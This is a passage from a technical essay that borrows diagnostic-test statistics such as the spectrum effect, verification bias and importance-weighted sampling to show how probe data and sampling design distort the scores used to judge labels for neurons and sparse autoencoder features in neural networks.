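*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (Barton, Ethier and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example. Suppose 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis have a certain antibody, rheumatoid factor, in their blood. A perfect test for the antibody then has a sensitivity of 80% for the disease. But in juvenile arthritis the antibody is more common when the disease starts later, so the same test has a lower sensitivity in younger patients. Barton and colleagues conclude that sensitivity has a definite value only for a particular test, disease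 and group of people. Likewise, a unit's sensitivity has a definite value only for a particular concept and population of inputs.

Introductory accounts often omit that sensitivity and specificity can depend on the group being tested. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes them as "inherently stable" and mentions only in brackets that population factors can make them vary.

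### Cases near the cut-off

Many diseases are a matter of degree, and doctors diagnose them when a measurement passes a cut-off. Most test errors occur in people close to that cut-off, so accuracy depends on how many such people a study includes.

Suppose a test is positive for 99% of people who are clearly ill, 70% of those just above the cut-off, 30% of those just below it and 1% of those who are clearly healthy. The table applies these four rates to three groups of 100 people.

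| Group | Clearly ill | Just above | Just below | Clearly healthy | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly clear cases | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Mostly borderline cases | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Mostly healthy | 2 | 8 | 20 | 70 | 10% | 0.76 | 0.93 |

Half the people are ill in each of the first two groups, yet sensitivity and specificity each differ by 14 percentage points between the groups. Sensitivity is lower still in the mostly healthy group because most of its few ill people are only just ill. Specificity is higher there than in the borderline group because most people without the disease are far from the cut-off.

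In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) simulated this with a continuous trait that the test measured with some error. When they shifted the whole population towards healthier values, prevalence and sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Over the range they simulated, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30%, and likelihood ratios such as Se/(1 − Sp) changed tenfold. They then gave the trait's distribution two separate peaks, which left fewer people near the cut-off. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the single-peaked population.

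In *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* (2018), Petraco, Dehbi and colleagues simulated an imaginary rapid cholesterol test and compared it with a laboratory test, using a cut-off of 5.7 mmol/L. They did this in two samples, keeping the measurement error almost constant and changing only the patients. One sample covered a wide range of cholesterol levels. The other imitated a general practice, where most patients had levels near the cut-off.

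| | Wide range | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 83% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 84% |
| Se/(1 − Sp) | 23.75 | 4.4 |
| ROC AUC | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Youden's index, calculated from the sensitivities and likelihood ratios, is 0.91 in the first sample and 0.65 in the second. Someone who saw only these scores might think the rapid test had become worse, but its typical error was still about 0.35 mmol/L.

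Petraco and colleagues suggest reporting accuracy separately for each band of cholesterol values. The resulting graph is V-shaped, with accuracy close to 100% at the extremes and about 50% at the cut-off. The graphs for the two samples were almost identical. Anyone who knows how cholesterol is distributed in a new population can use the graph to estimate the test's overall accuracy there.

Many concepts come in degrees. Someone who marks passages as "legal language" has to decide how formal or technical a passage must be to count. A collection of contracts and recipes contains few borderline passages, while a collection of business emails contains many. A unit that tracks legal language equally well in both will look more accurate on the contracts and recipes.

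### Evidence from clinical studies

Ransohoff and Feinstein first described the spectrum effect in 1978. They observed, according to Usher-Smith and colleagues, that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

A well-known case is carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that researchers hoped would reveal bowel cancer. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett recount in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* that levels were raised in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer and much lower in healthy people. Later studies included patients with earlier cancers, which are harder to detect, and patients with other cancers or gut disorders, which are easier to mistake for bowel cancer. The test's accuracy fell so far that doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening.

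The later studies changed both groups of patients, so the fall in accuracy had at least two possible causes. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) isolates sensitivity better by comparing people with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. Pathologists examined tissue under a microscope for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, and a DNA test for the bacterium served as the reference standard.

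| | Portugal | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 106 | 102 |
| Infected, according to the DNA test | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| Infections found by microscope | 100 of 104 (96.2%) | 63 of 95 (66.3%) |
| Mild infections, among those found by both methods | 5.0% | 20.6% |

Sensitivity differed by thirty percentage points, although prevalence differed by only five. The same experienced pathologists examined both sets of samples, and the gap remained after the researchers excluded people who reported earlier treatment. The researchers think infections in Mozambique were easier to miss because they involved fewer bacteria. The figures for mild infections support this, although the missed infections have no density score because the pathologists saw no bacteria to count.

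Larger reviews suggest that such differences are common. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend. In one of the meta-analyses, on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% at the lowest prevalence (25%) to 98% at the highest (82%), while specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

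A later analysis of 6,909 accuracy studies from 552 meta-analyses found that sensitivity tended to be higher, and specificity lower, in studies with higher prevalence. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds of a negative result in people without it were 0.47 times those in the lowest quarter. If a test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest quarter, these ratios would mean about 85% and 81% in the highest.

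Both changes go in the same direction as in the simulations where a whole population shifts towards illness, but they could have other explanations. *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence*, a published reply to the larger analysis, objects that the 6,909 results come from different tests for different diseases. It also notes that tests need very high specificity where a disease is rare. If researchers choose tests or cut-offs to suit their setting, specificity will be higher at low prevalence even if the patients are alike.

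The objection about mixing different diseases is only partly convincing. The analysis grouped studies by prevalence within each meta-analysis, and separate models for individual meta-analyses gave the same overall pattern. But the data cannot rule out that researchers used different cut-offs for the same test.

### Prevalence as a warning sign

A change in prevalence does not by itself change sensitivity. If a study recruits twice as many ill patients with the same range of severity, prevalence rises and the expected sensitivity stays the same, because the calculation uses only the ill patients. Prevalence and sensitivity tend to change together because something else affects both. A hospital clinic, for example, sees more people with a disease than a general practice does, and its patients are often more seriously ill.

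A large difference in prevalence is therefore a reason to suspect a different case mix but, as the *Helicobacter* study shows, similar prevalences are weak evidence that the mix is the same.

Adjusting for prevalence therefore corrects only part of the difference between two settings. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a doctor considering a new test for bacterial infections. About 10% of the doctor's patients with cold symptoms have such an infection. A hospital study reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, which gives a PPV of 78% at a prevalence of 10%. A study in the general population reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which gives a PPV of 50% at the same prevalence. A doctor who adjusted the hospital figures perfectly for prevalence could still be much too confident in a positive result.

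The same applies to unit labels scored at a standard prevalence, because the adjustment assumes that the kinds of examples with and without the concept stay the same.

### Faint examples and near-misses

Faint or unusual examples of a concept, such as a half-hidden dog or a legal clause in plain English, usually lower a unit's sensitivity, much as mild infections do for a diagnostic test. Near-misses, which are inputs that lack the concept but resemble inputs that have it, lower specificity, as similar diseases do. This loss of specificity matters most when the concept is rare.

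The next example keeps the prevalence of both candidate labels fixed and changes only the near-misses. A unit fires on 90% of dogs, 60% of wolves and foxes, 1% of birds and fish, and 0.1% of images without an animal. Two probe sets each contain 10,000 images: 100 of dogs, 1,000 of other animals and 8,900 without an animal. The other animals are mostly birds and fish in the first set and mostly wolves and foxes in the second.

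| | Mostly birds and fish | Mostly wolves and foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves and foxes | 50 | 800 |
| Birds and fish | 950 | 200 |
| Firings on images without a dog | 48 | 491 |
| Sensitivity, "dog" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity, "dog" | 0.995 | 0.950 |
| Se + Sp − 1, "dog" | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| PPV, "dog" | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| F1, "dog" | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| F1, "animal" | 0.21 | 0.68 |

"Dog" has the highest F1 in one set and "animal" has the highest in the other, although dogs make up 1% of both sets and animals 11%. Recomputing the scores at a standard prevalence would not remove this difference, because the prevalences already match. Youden's index for "dog" barely changes between the sets, because a specificity of 0.950 still looks high.

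"Member of the dog family", which covers dogs, wolves and foxes, describes this unit better than either label. Its F1 would be 0.83 in one set and 0.77 in the other, higher than both alternatives each time. When the data contains few wolves and foxes, however, "dog" scores close enough that a researcher might never look for a better label.

A test with only a few negative examples could easily miss the problem. In the set with mostly birds and fish, wolves and foxes account for 30 of the 48 false firings but only 0.5% of the images without a dog. A random sample of 50 images without a dog would have a 78% chance of containing no wolves or foxes, and the label "dog" would then appear to have almost perfect specificity.

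Text features can have the same problem with faint or unusual examples. Some of the features McCann found under the shared label "plural nouns" fired mainly in algebra or scientific writing. A feature that fires mainly in algebra could have high sensitivity for "plural nouns" on a probe set of algebra textbooks, but it would miss most plural nouns in novels, so the label would look too broad. Testing whether "plural nouns in algebra" is a better label requires probe data that include plural nouns from other kinds of text and algebra without plural nouns.

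### One network, two image collections

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the clearest test of how changing the dataset affects the labels given to real neurons. They took a network trained to recognise 365 types of scene and labelled its neurons twice with Network Dissection, once using 19,733 images from ADE20k and once using 10,103 from Pascal.

In the second-to-last layer, 123 neurons had a label above the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04 with both collections. About half of them had very different labels with the two collections (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). The counts may differ because of borderline pairs, since deciding whether "runway" and "airplane" are similar takes judgement.

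| Neuron | ADE20k label | Pascal label | IoU in ADE20k | IoU in Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 435 | runway | airplane | about 0.07 | 0.189 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 185 | chair | horse | 0.077 | 0.153 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

Few of the label changes seem to come from neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, with a different one showing up in each collection. Of the 69 neurons counted in the appendix, only 7 scored above 0.04 for both concepts.

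The full list of labels suggests that some were poor substitutes for a concept that neither collection captured well. Seven neurons were labeled "pool table" with ADE20k but got seven different labels with Pascal: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV. The seven probably weren't all pool table detectors. Five of them had an IoU below 0.07 for "pool table".

Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar differences with two other methods. One explained the network's scene predictions as weighted sums of concepts. For a hockey arena, the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For a corn field, dog was among the main concepts only with Pascal.

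The other method learns a concept activation vector, a direction in activation space that separates images with a concept from images without it. They learned two vectors, one from each collection, for each of 32 concepts. The vectors separated the images well, with an average ROC AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. (The text gives 0.078 and a table gives 0.087.)

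This low similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. A layer with hundreds of activations can contain many directions that separate the same images almost equally well, so even two random halves of one collection might produce quite different vectors. The similarity between those vectors would be a useful baseline.

The researchers only suspected that differences in the data distribution caused the changes. Their example was that dogs were much more common in Pascal. This could help explain why "dog" appeared in the corn field explanation, but it cannot directly explain the changes in neuron labels, because none of the 123 neurons was labelled "dog" with either collection. Neuron 185 changed from "chair" to "horse" even though chairs had similar prevalences, 16.7% in ADE20k and 13.5% in Pascal. Prevalence could still have caused this change, since horses may have been more common in Pascal,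 and IoU depends on the area a concept covers as well as the number of images it appears in.

The mix of examples also differed. Pascal's bedroom images tended to show a person or animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's showed whole bedrooms. Of the tree farm images, only Pascal's had people in them. The annotations used different words for the same thing, such as "bus" and "autobus", and may have differed in other ways. Since prevalence, the mix of examples and annotation changed together, the experiment shows that labels depend on the probe data but cannot show how much each factor contributed.

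Follow-up experiments could separate the effects of prevalence, image content and annotation. For neuron 185, researchers could randomly delete horse images from Pascal until horses were as rare as in ADE20k. The remaining horse images would still be typical of Pascal. If the neuron were still labeled "horse", the higher prevalence of horses in Pascal could not fully explain the label. Researchers could test the effect of annotation differences by re-annotating both datasets with the same list of concepts and the same instructions.

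Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing probe data that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the original network's scene predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k was closer to the training data but still quite different from it. For a bird-recognition network whose training and test images were similar, the match was 89.3%.

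Their advice makes sense for finding out what a network learned from its training data. But interpreting a unit's firings while the network is in use requires probe data that resemble the inputs it will receive, and the mix of examples in those inputs may differ from that in the training data.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Researchers had already seen the same problem in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an influential early language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of novels. For each neuron they studied in the final layer, they looked at the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most strongly.

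Each collection of sentences would have supported a different, confident label for neuron 221. Its top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In the novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

To see how common this was, the researchers examined 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions in activation space and 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two people looked for a shared pattern in each set, without knowing whether its sentences were random. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

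The result for random directions matters most for labelling because it shows that a clear pattern in a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the unit represents a concept. BERT's training gives random directions no special role, yet their top sentences looked as meaningful as those for neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The collections occupied different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Within each region, sentences with similar content lay close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction were likely to be neighbours and share a topic. The people looking for patterns also varied in how many they found, from 0.56 per direction for one person to 1.6 for another.

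Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, but most of the relationships in any one collection did not hold in all the others.

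These results may not apply directly to sparse autoencoder features. The researchers studied neurons that summarise whole sentences, while a sparse autoencoder learns directions that are inactive on most tokens. But the risk remains, because a feature's top examples can only come from the texts in the probe data.

Looking only at top examples probably made the illusion worse. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that even if a neuron represents a concept, its top sentences may have other things in common, and a reader may pick the wrong one. If a direction combines ten concepts, its top ten sentences may each show a different concept and have no visible pattern.

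A more varied text collection helps only if the top examples are varied too. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict a particular next token, using the Pile, a large collection of many kinds of text. Each neuron's examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes consistent behaviour more convincing. But the paper acknowledges that a neuron might reach its highest activations in only one kind of text, so all its top examples could come from there. It leaves activations below the top range for future work. In the BERT study, the ten Quora sentences for each neuron were the top 0.006% of that collection, so they were poor evidence of what the neuron did on the other 164,236 sentences.

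## Choosing examples by how strongly the unit fires

Checking a label on every input is too expensive when a person or a language model has to judge each one, so researchers check a sample. If a unit fires on one token in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 tokens has only about a 1% chance of including a token where it fires. Most pipelines therefore choose examples by how strongly the unit fires. This guarantees that the judge sees examples where the unit fires, but it changes some of the scores.

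### Which scores survive the sampling

Suppose a pipeline samples a share s₁ of the active inputs and a much smaller share s₀ of the inactive ones, choosing at random within each group. On average, the four cells of the sample then contain s₁a, s₁b, s₀c and s₀d inputs. PPV uses only the two active cells, so s₁ cancels:

PPV in the sample = s₁a / (s₁a + s₁b) = a / (a + b)

Sensitivity uses one active cell and one inactive cell, so nothing cancels:

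Sensitivity in the sample = s₁a / (s₁a + s₀c)

Sampling by activation therefore preserves PPV but distorts sensitivity, because it inflates the ratio of detected to missed examples, a/c, by a factor of s₁/s₀.

Sampling by concept, by contrast, preserves sensitivity and specificity but distorts PPV. The earlier example unit, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99, has a PPV of 0.07 when one input in 1,000 contains the concept. In a sample of 100 inputs with the concept and 100 without, it would fire correctly 80 times and wrongly once, giving a PPV of 0.99.

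F1, IoU and correlation combine cells from both rows and both columns of the table, so either kind of sampling distorts them.

The rule for PPV holds only if the unit's activity alone decides which inputs the judge sees. Similarly, *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a medical test's predictive values stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the definitive examination, but not if doctors also consider other information about the patient. A pipeline that searched for inactive examples using words in the label would violate this condition. If the judge sees only the strongest activations, PPV describes those and not the weaker ones.

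### What common designs leave out

| Design | What it measures | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples only | a and b among the strongest firings | c, d and all weaker firings |
| Half top, half random | a and b among the strongest firings, c and d roughly | Most weaker firings, and c if the concept is rare |
| Equal numbers of active and inactive examples | The ratio of a to b and the ratio of c to d | The relative size of the two rows |
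| Inputs generated from the label | The ratio of a to c on generated inputs | b, d and the natural mix of examples |

The second and third designs are nearly the same for a unit that rarely fires, because the random half contains almost no active inputs. Correlation computed on a sample of half top-activating and half random inputs failed the metric tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, mainly because it did not detect overly broad labels.

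The detection test described earlier uses the third design. EleutherAI draws activating examples from across the deciles of a feature's activations and adds twenty random examples that do not activate it. Sampling across deciles improves on using only the top examples because it includes weak firings. But the twenty inactive examples have to represent nearly all the text in the probe data.

In the fourth design, researchers usually add ordinary inputs for comparison. These inputs give the ratio of b to d, but PPV still depends on how common the concept is outside the test.

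### How a balanced sample hides a broad label

Suppose a feature responds mainly to passages about goalkeepers, and an explainer labels it "sport". A judge finds sport in 90% of the passages that activate the feature and 5% of those that don't. The first column below covers a balanced sample of 200 passages, and the second covers all 100,000 passages in the probe data, 0.1% of which activate the feature.

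| | Balanced sample | All passages |
|---|---|---|
| Active, sport (a) | 90 | 90 |
| Active, no sport (b) | 10 | 10 |
| Inactive, sport (c) | 5 | 4,995 |
| Inactive, no sport (d) | 95 | 94,905 |
| PPV | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 0.947 | 0.018 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Balanced accuracy, activity as truth | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Balanced accuracy, concept as truth | 0.926 | 0.509 |

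The feature does not fire on 98% of passages about sport, yet its label looks excellent in the balanced sample. The pipeline was 999 times as likely to choose a passage where the feature fires as one where it doesn't, which raised the ratio of detected to missed sport passages from 0.018 to 18.

Balanced accuracy with the unit's activity as the truth is 0.925 in both columns, because sampling by activation preserves the two success rates it averages. The sample therefore estimates this score correctly, but the score is barely affected by sport passages in which the unit is inactive. These make up 5% of inactive passages and lower the score by only 2.5 percentage points, even though there are 55 of them for every sport passage in which the unit fires.

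The feature would detect at least half of the sport passages only if sport appeared in no more than about one in 1,100 inactive passages. Twenty inactive passages are too few to establish a rate that low. Even at the true rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the twenty mentions sport, in which case the label would appear to have perfect sensitivity.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when the definitive test for a disease is expensive or invasive. Doctors mostly give it to people whose first test was positive, so researchers have little data on people whose first test was negative. Begg and Greenes warned in 1983 that leaving out patients who never had the definitive test can seriously bias estimates of sensitivity and specificity, an error now known as verification bias.

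Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| | Biopsy finds cancer | Biopsy finds none | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan has a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%, and a specificity of 35/60, or 58%. The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that people without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied people with the same scan result. About 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans would then have cancer (100 × 50/75), as would 50 of the 400 with normal scans (400 × 5/40). Sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%, so the scan is worse at detecting cancer and better at identifying people without it than the biopsy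 group suggested. PPV stays at 67%.

Some studies make a different mistake by counting everyone without a biopsy as healthy. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, modelled a cancer screening trial with a true sensitivity of 86%, in which only a tenth of the people whose cancer the test missed were ever diagnosed. The trial would observe a sensitivity of about 98%, because most of the missed cancers would be left out of the calculation. They also cite a real breast-screening trial in which two tests missed the same 81 of 335 cancers. Those 81 were found only because the researchers had planned an extra follow-up period.

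A labelling pipeline would make an extreme version of this mistake if it checked for the concept only where the unit fired and assumed the concept was absent everywhere else. Every label with at least one correct firing would then have a sensitivity of 1.

### Weighting each example

The Begg and Greenes correction is a special case of inverse-probability weighting, which counts a sampled input as ten inputs if it had a one in ten chance of being selected.

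Let zᵢ be 1 if input i belongs to a particular cell of the table and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be its chance of selection. The input contributes zᵢ/pᵢ to the weighted count if the pipeline selects it, and nothing if not. Its expected contribution is

pᵢ · (zᵢ / pᵢ) = zᵢ

Adding this up over all inputs gives the true count for the cell. The result holds for any selection probabilities, as long as none is zero. Weighting therefore cannot correct a test that used only top-activating examples, because the inactive inputs had zero probability of being selected.

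In the "sport" example, the pipeline selected all 100 active passages, so each has a weight of 1. It selected 100 of the 99,900 inactive passages, so each of those 100 has a weight of 999. The five selected inactive passages about sport therefore count as 4,995, and the other 95 count as 94,905. The second column of the table shows these weighted counts, which give a sensitivity of 0.018.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. A different random sample could easily have contained two or nine inactive passages about sport instead of five, which would give a weighted sensitivity of 0.043 or 0.010. Despite this fourfold difference, the estimate is still accurate enough to reject the label. The unweighted sensitivity would vary less, from 0.98 to 0.91, but all of those values are badly wrong.

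Confirming a good label is much harder. Suppose another label has the same 90 correct firings, but its concept appears in only one inactive passage in 10,000, so its true sensitivity is 0.90. No sample of 100 inactive passages could give an estimate near 0.90. About 99% of such samples would contain no example of the concept, giving a weighted estimate of 1.00, and most of the rest would contain one example, giving an estimate of 0.08.

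Cronin and Vickers show the same instability in their scan example by changing how many of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan find cancer:

| Cancers found after a normal scan | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people with a true ROC AUC of 0.75. When 10% of people had the definitive test, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, but the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.77 when everyone had the test. Verifying more people did not help if the sample still contained few false negatives. One published study they re-examined had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. The study had found no false negatives, and a single one would have reduced the sensitivity to 70%.

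### Using a limited number of ratings well

The weighted estimate is noisy because a random draw of inactive inputs seldom includes the few that contain the concept. A pipeline can use importance sampling to search for those inputs deliberately, as long as it records each input's chance of selection and weights the input accordingly.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of sampling to have crowdworkers evaluate labels for neurons in image networks. It scored labels by correlation over a probe dataset of 50,000 images. Rating every image would have cost about $600 for one neuron and one label. A small uniform sample would be cheap but uninformative, since 180 random images have an 84% chance of including none from a class that makes up 0.1% of the data.

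Correlation is the average, over all images, of āᵢ · c̄ᵢ. Here āᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i and c̄ᵢ is the concept mark, both after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Images with a large product contribute most, so the estimate is most precise when an image's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its product. The concept marks are unknown before the study. The researchers therefore used guesses from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, and mixed in some uniform sampling:

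q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

Each selected image has a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the uniform probability. The uniform part gives every image a selection probability of at least p(x)/5, so no weight can be larger than 5. In the "sport" example, by contrast, an inactive passage weighed 999 times as much as an active one. Because selection depends on both the activation and the likely presence of the concept, estimates of both PPV and sensitivity would be biased without the weights.

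Importance sampling reached the accuracy of uniform sampling with roughly 13 to 15 times fewer images, but the gain depended on how well SigLIP recognised the concept. With 180 images per neuron, importance sampling reduced the average error in the estimated correlation from 68% to 9% of the true value for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts that SigLIP recognised little better than chance, the error was 27% with either method.

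The crowdworkers' ratings disagreed with ImageNet's labels about 23% of the time. The researchers collected three ratings per image and used Bayes' rule to turn them into a probability that the concept was present. From a starting probability of 5%, three "yes" ratings raise it to 66%, but two "yes" and one "no" raise it only to 15%. The researchers could also use SigLIP's guess for the image as the starting probability. Combining this with importance sampling made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper.

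In the main study, raters judged labels from five methods for 100 neurons in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. With 180 images per label and three ratings per image, the study cost $2.16 per label and $2,160 in total. Uniform sampling with majority votes would have cost about $90,000. In a trial run against known labels, the average error in the correlation at this budget was about 20% when the starting point was SigLIP's guesses and 25% when it was a fixed 5%.

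The table gives the average correlation for each method. "With SigLIP" and "fixed 5%" refer to the starting probability.

| Method | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP | ResNet-50, fixed 5% | ViT-B-16, fixed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |
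| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |

Linear Explanations had the best score in every column. It normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat, but in this comparison it could use only one concept. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes the method's success to fitting the whole range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use language models to write labels, concentrate on the strongest activations and tend to produce labels that are too specific.

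The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than the ranking of the methods. The study's version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so starting from SigLIP's guesses may favour it. With the fixed 5%, its average lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 0.067 to 0.016 and is not statistically significant in either network. All the correlations are low, so even the best method's labels account for little of what these neurons do.

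### Clear cases and healthy controls

Case-control studies of medical tests recruit people by disease instead of by test result. They test one group known to have the disease and a separate group without it. The sampling rule implies that this should preserve sensitivity and specificity, but such studies often make tests look more accurate than they are.

Two reviews measured the effect with the diagnostic odds ratio, ad/(bc). They divided its value in studies with a flaw by its value in studies without it, so a result above 1 means the flaw makes tests look better. In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests and found a ratio of 3.0 for case-control designs. Bias of this size would make a test with 86% sensitivity and specificity appear to have 91% for both. They also found a ratio of 2.2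 for studies that verified positive and negative results with different reference tests. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes and colleagues, 2006) gives a ratio of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 37.3.

The spectrum effect probably explains these ratios, since a study can recruit severe cases and healthy volunteers and leave out the people in between. Recruiting more people with the disease cannot explain them, because the shares of people the study includes with the disease (t₁) and without it (t₀) both cancel in ad/(bc).

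The diagnostic odds ratio also cannot reveal simple verification bias. In the scan example, it stays at 14 after the correction, even though sensitivity falls by 34 percentage points. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* suggests that opposite effects on sensitivity and specificity may explain why both reviews found no significant change for some kinds of bias.

Tests of unit labels can easily end up comparing the equivalent of severe cases with healthy controls. A language model asked to write about sport will probably produce passages that are plainly about sport, while a random passage from the probe data will usually have nothing to do with sport. A unit can separate these two groups well and still miss passing mentions of sport, or fire on related topics such as fitness equipment.

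### Generating text from the feature's own examples

When a text written from a feature's label fails to activate the feature, the label may be inaccurate or the feature may be unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) removed the label from the test to measure how reliable the features themselves are.

For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it. Ten were the strongest examples, and five were sampled with weights based on activation. They gave these to GPT-4.1 mini and asked for ten new texts with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity was the share of the new texts that activated it.

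The main analysis used a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 2,061 testable features, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. A high interpretability score therefore does not guarantee that a feature fires reliably, although only 6% of the high-scoring features failed to fire on at least half of the new texts.

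The generated texts seem to have been fair tests. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with examples that had activated it. They rated 79% of the generated texts indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for real activating texts.

Larger autoencoders had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of missed examples is feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, fires. Tian and colleagues excluded features that activated fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and features that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the features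 in the million-feature autoencoders, so the averages describe the more common and probably simpler features.

High sensitivity on this test does not show that a label is right. For the goalkeeper feature, GPT-4.1 mini would get examples about goalkeepers and write ten similar texts. The feature could fire on all ten even if its label, "sport", were far too broad. In early experiments, Tian and colleagues found that adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they suspected that the descriptions were sometimes too general.

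### FADE's separate measures

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested the label itself on two kinds of sample. For their first measure, clarity, a language model writes texts from the label, and the score shows how well the feature's activation separates them from random natural texts. The score is |2·AUC − 1|, where AUC is the ROC AUC with the concept as the ground truth, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

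Two other measures, responsiveness and purity, use natural texts, some taken from the unit's strongest activations and others from lower percentiles. A language model rates whether each text expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and both measures leave out the partial cases. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the remaining texts, while purity is in effect the AUPRC on those texts, with the ratings as ground truth. Leaving out the partial cases probably raises both scores, since it removes the hardest examples.

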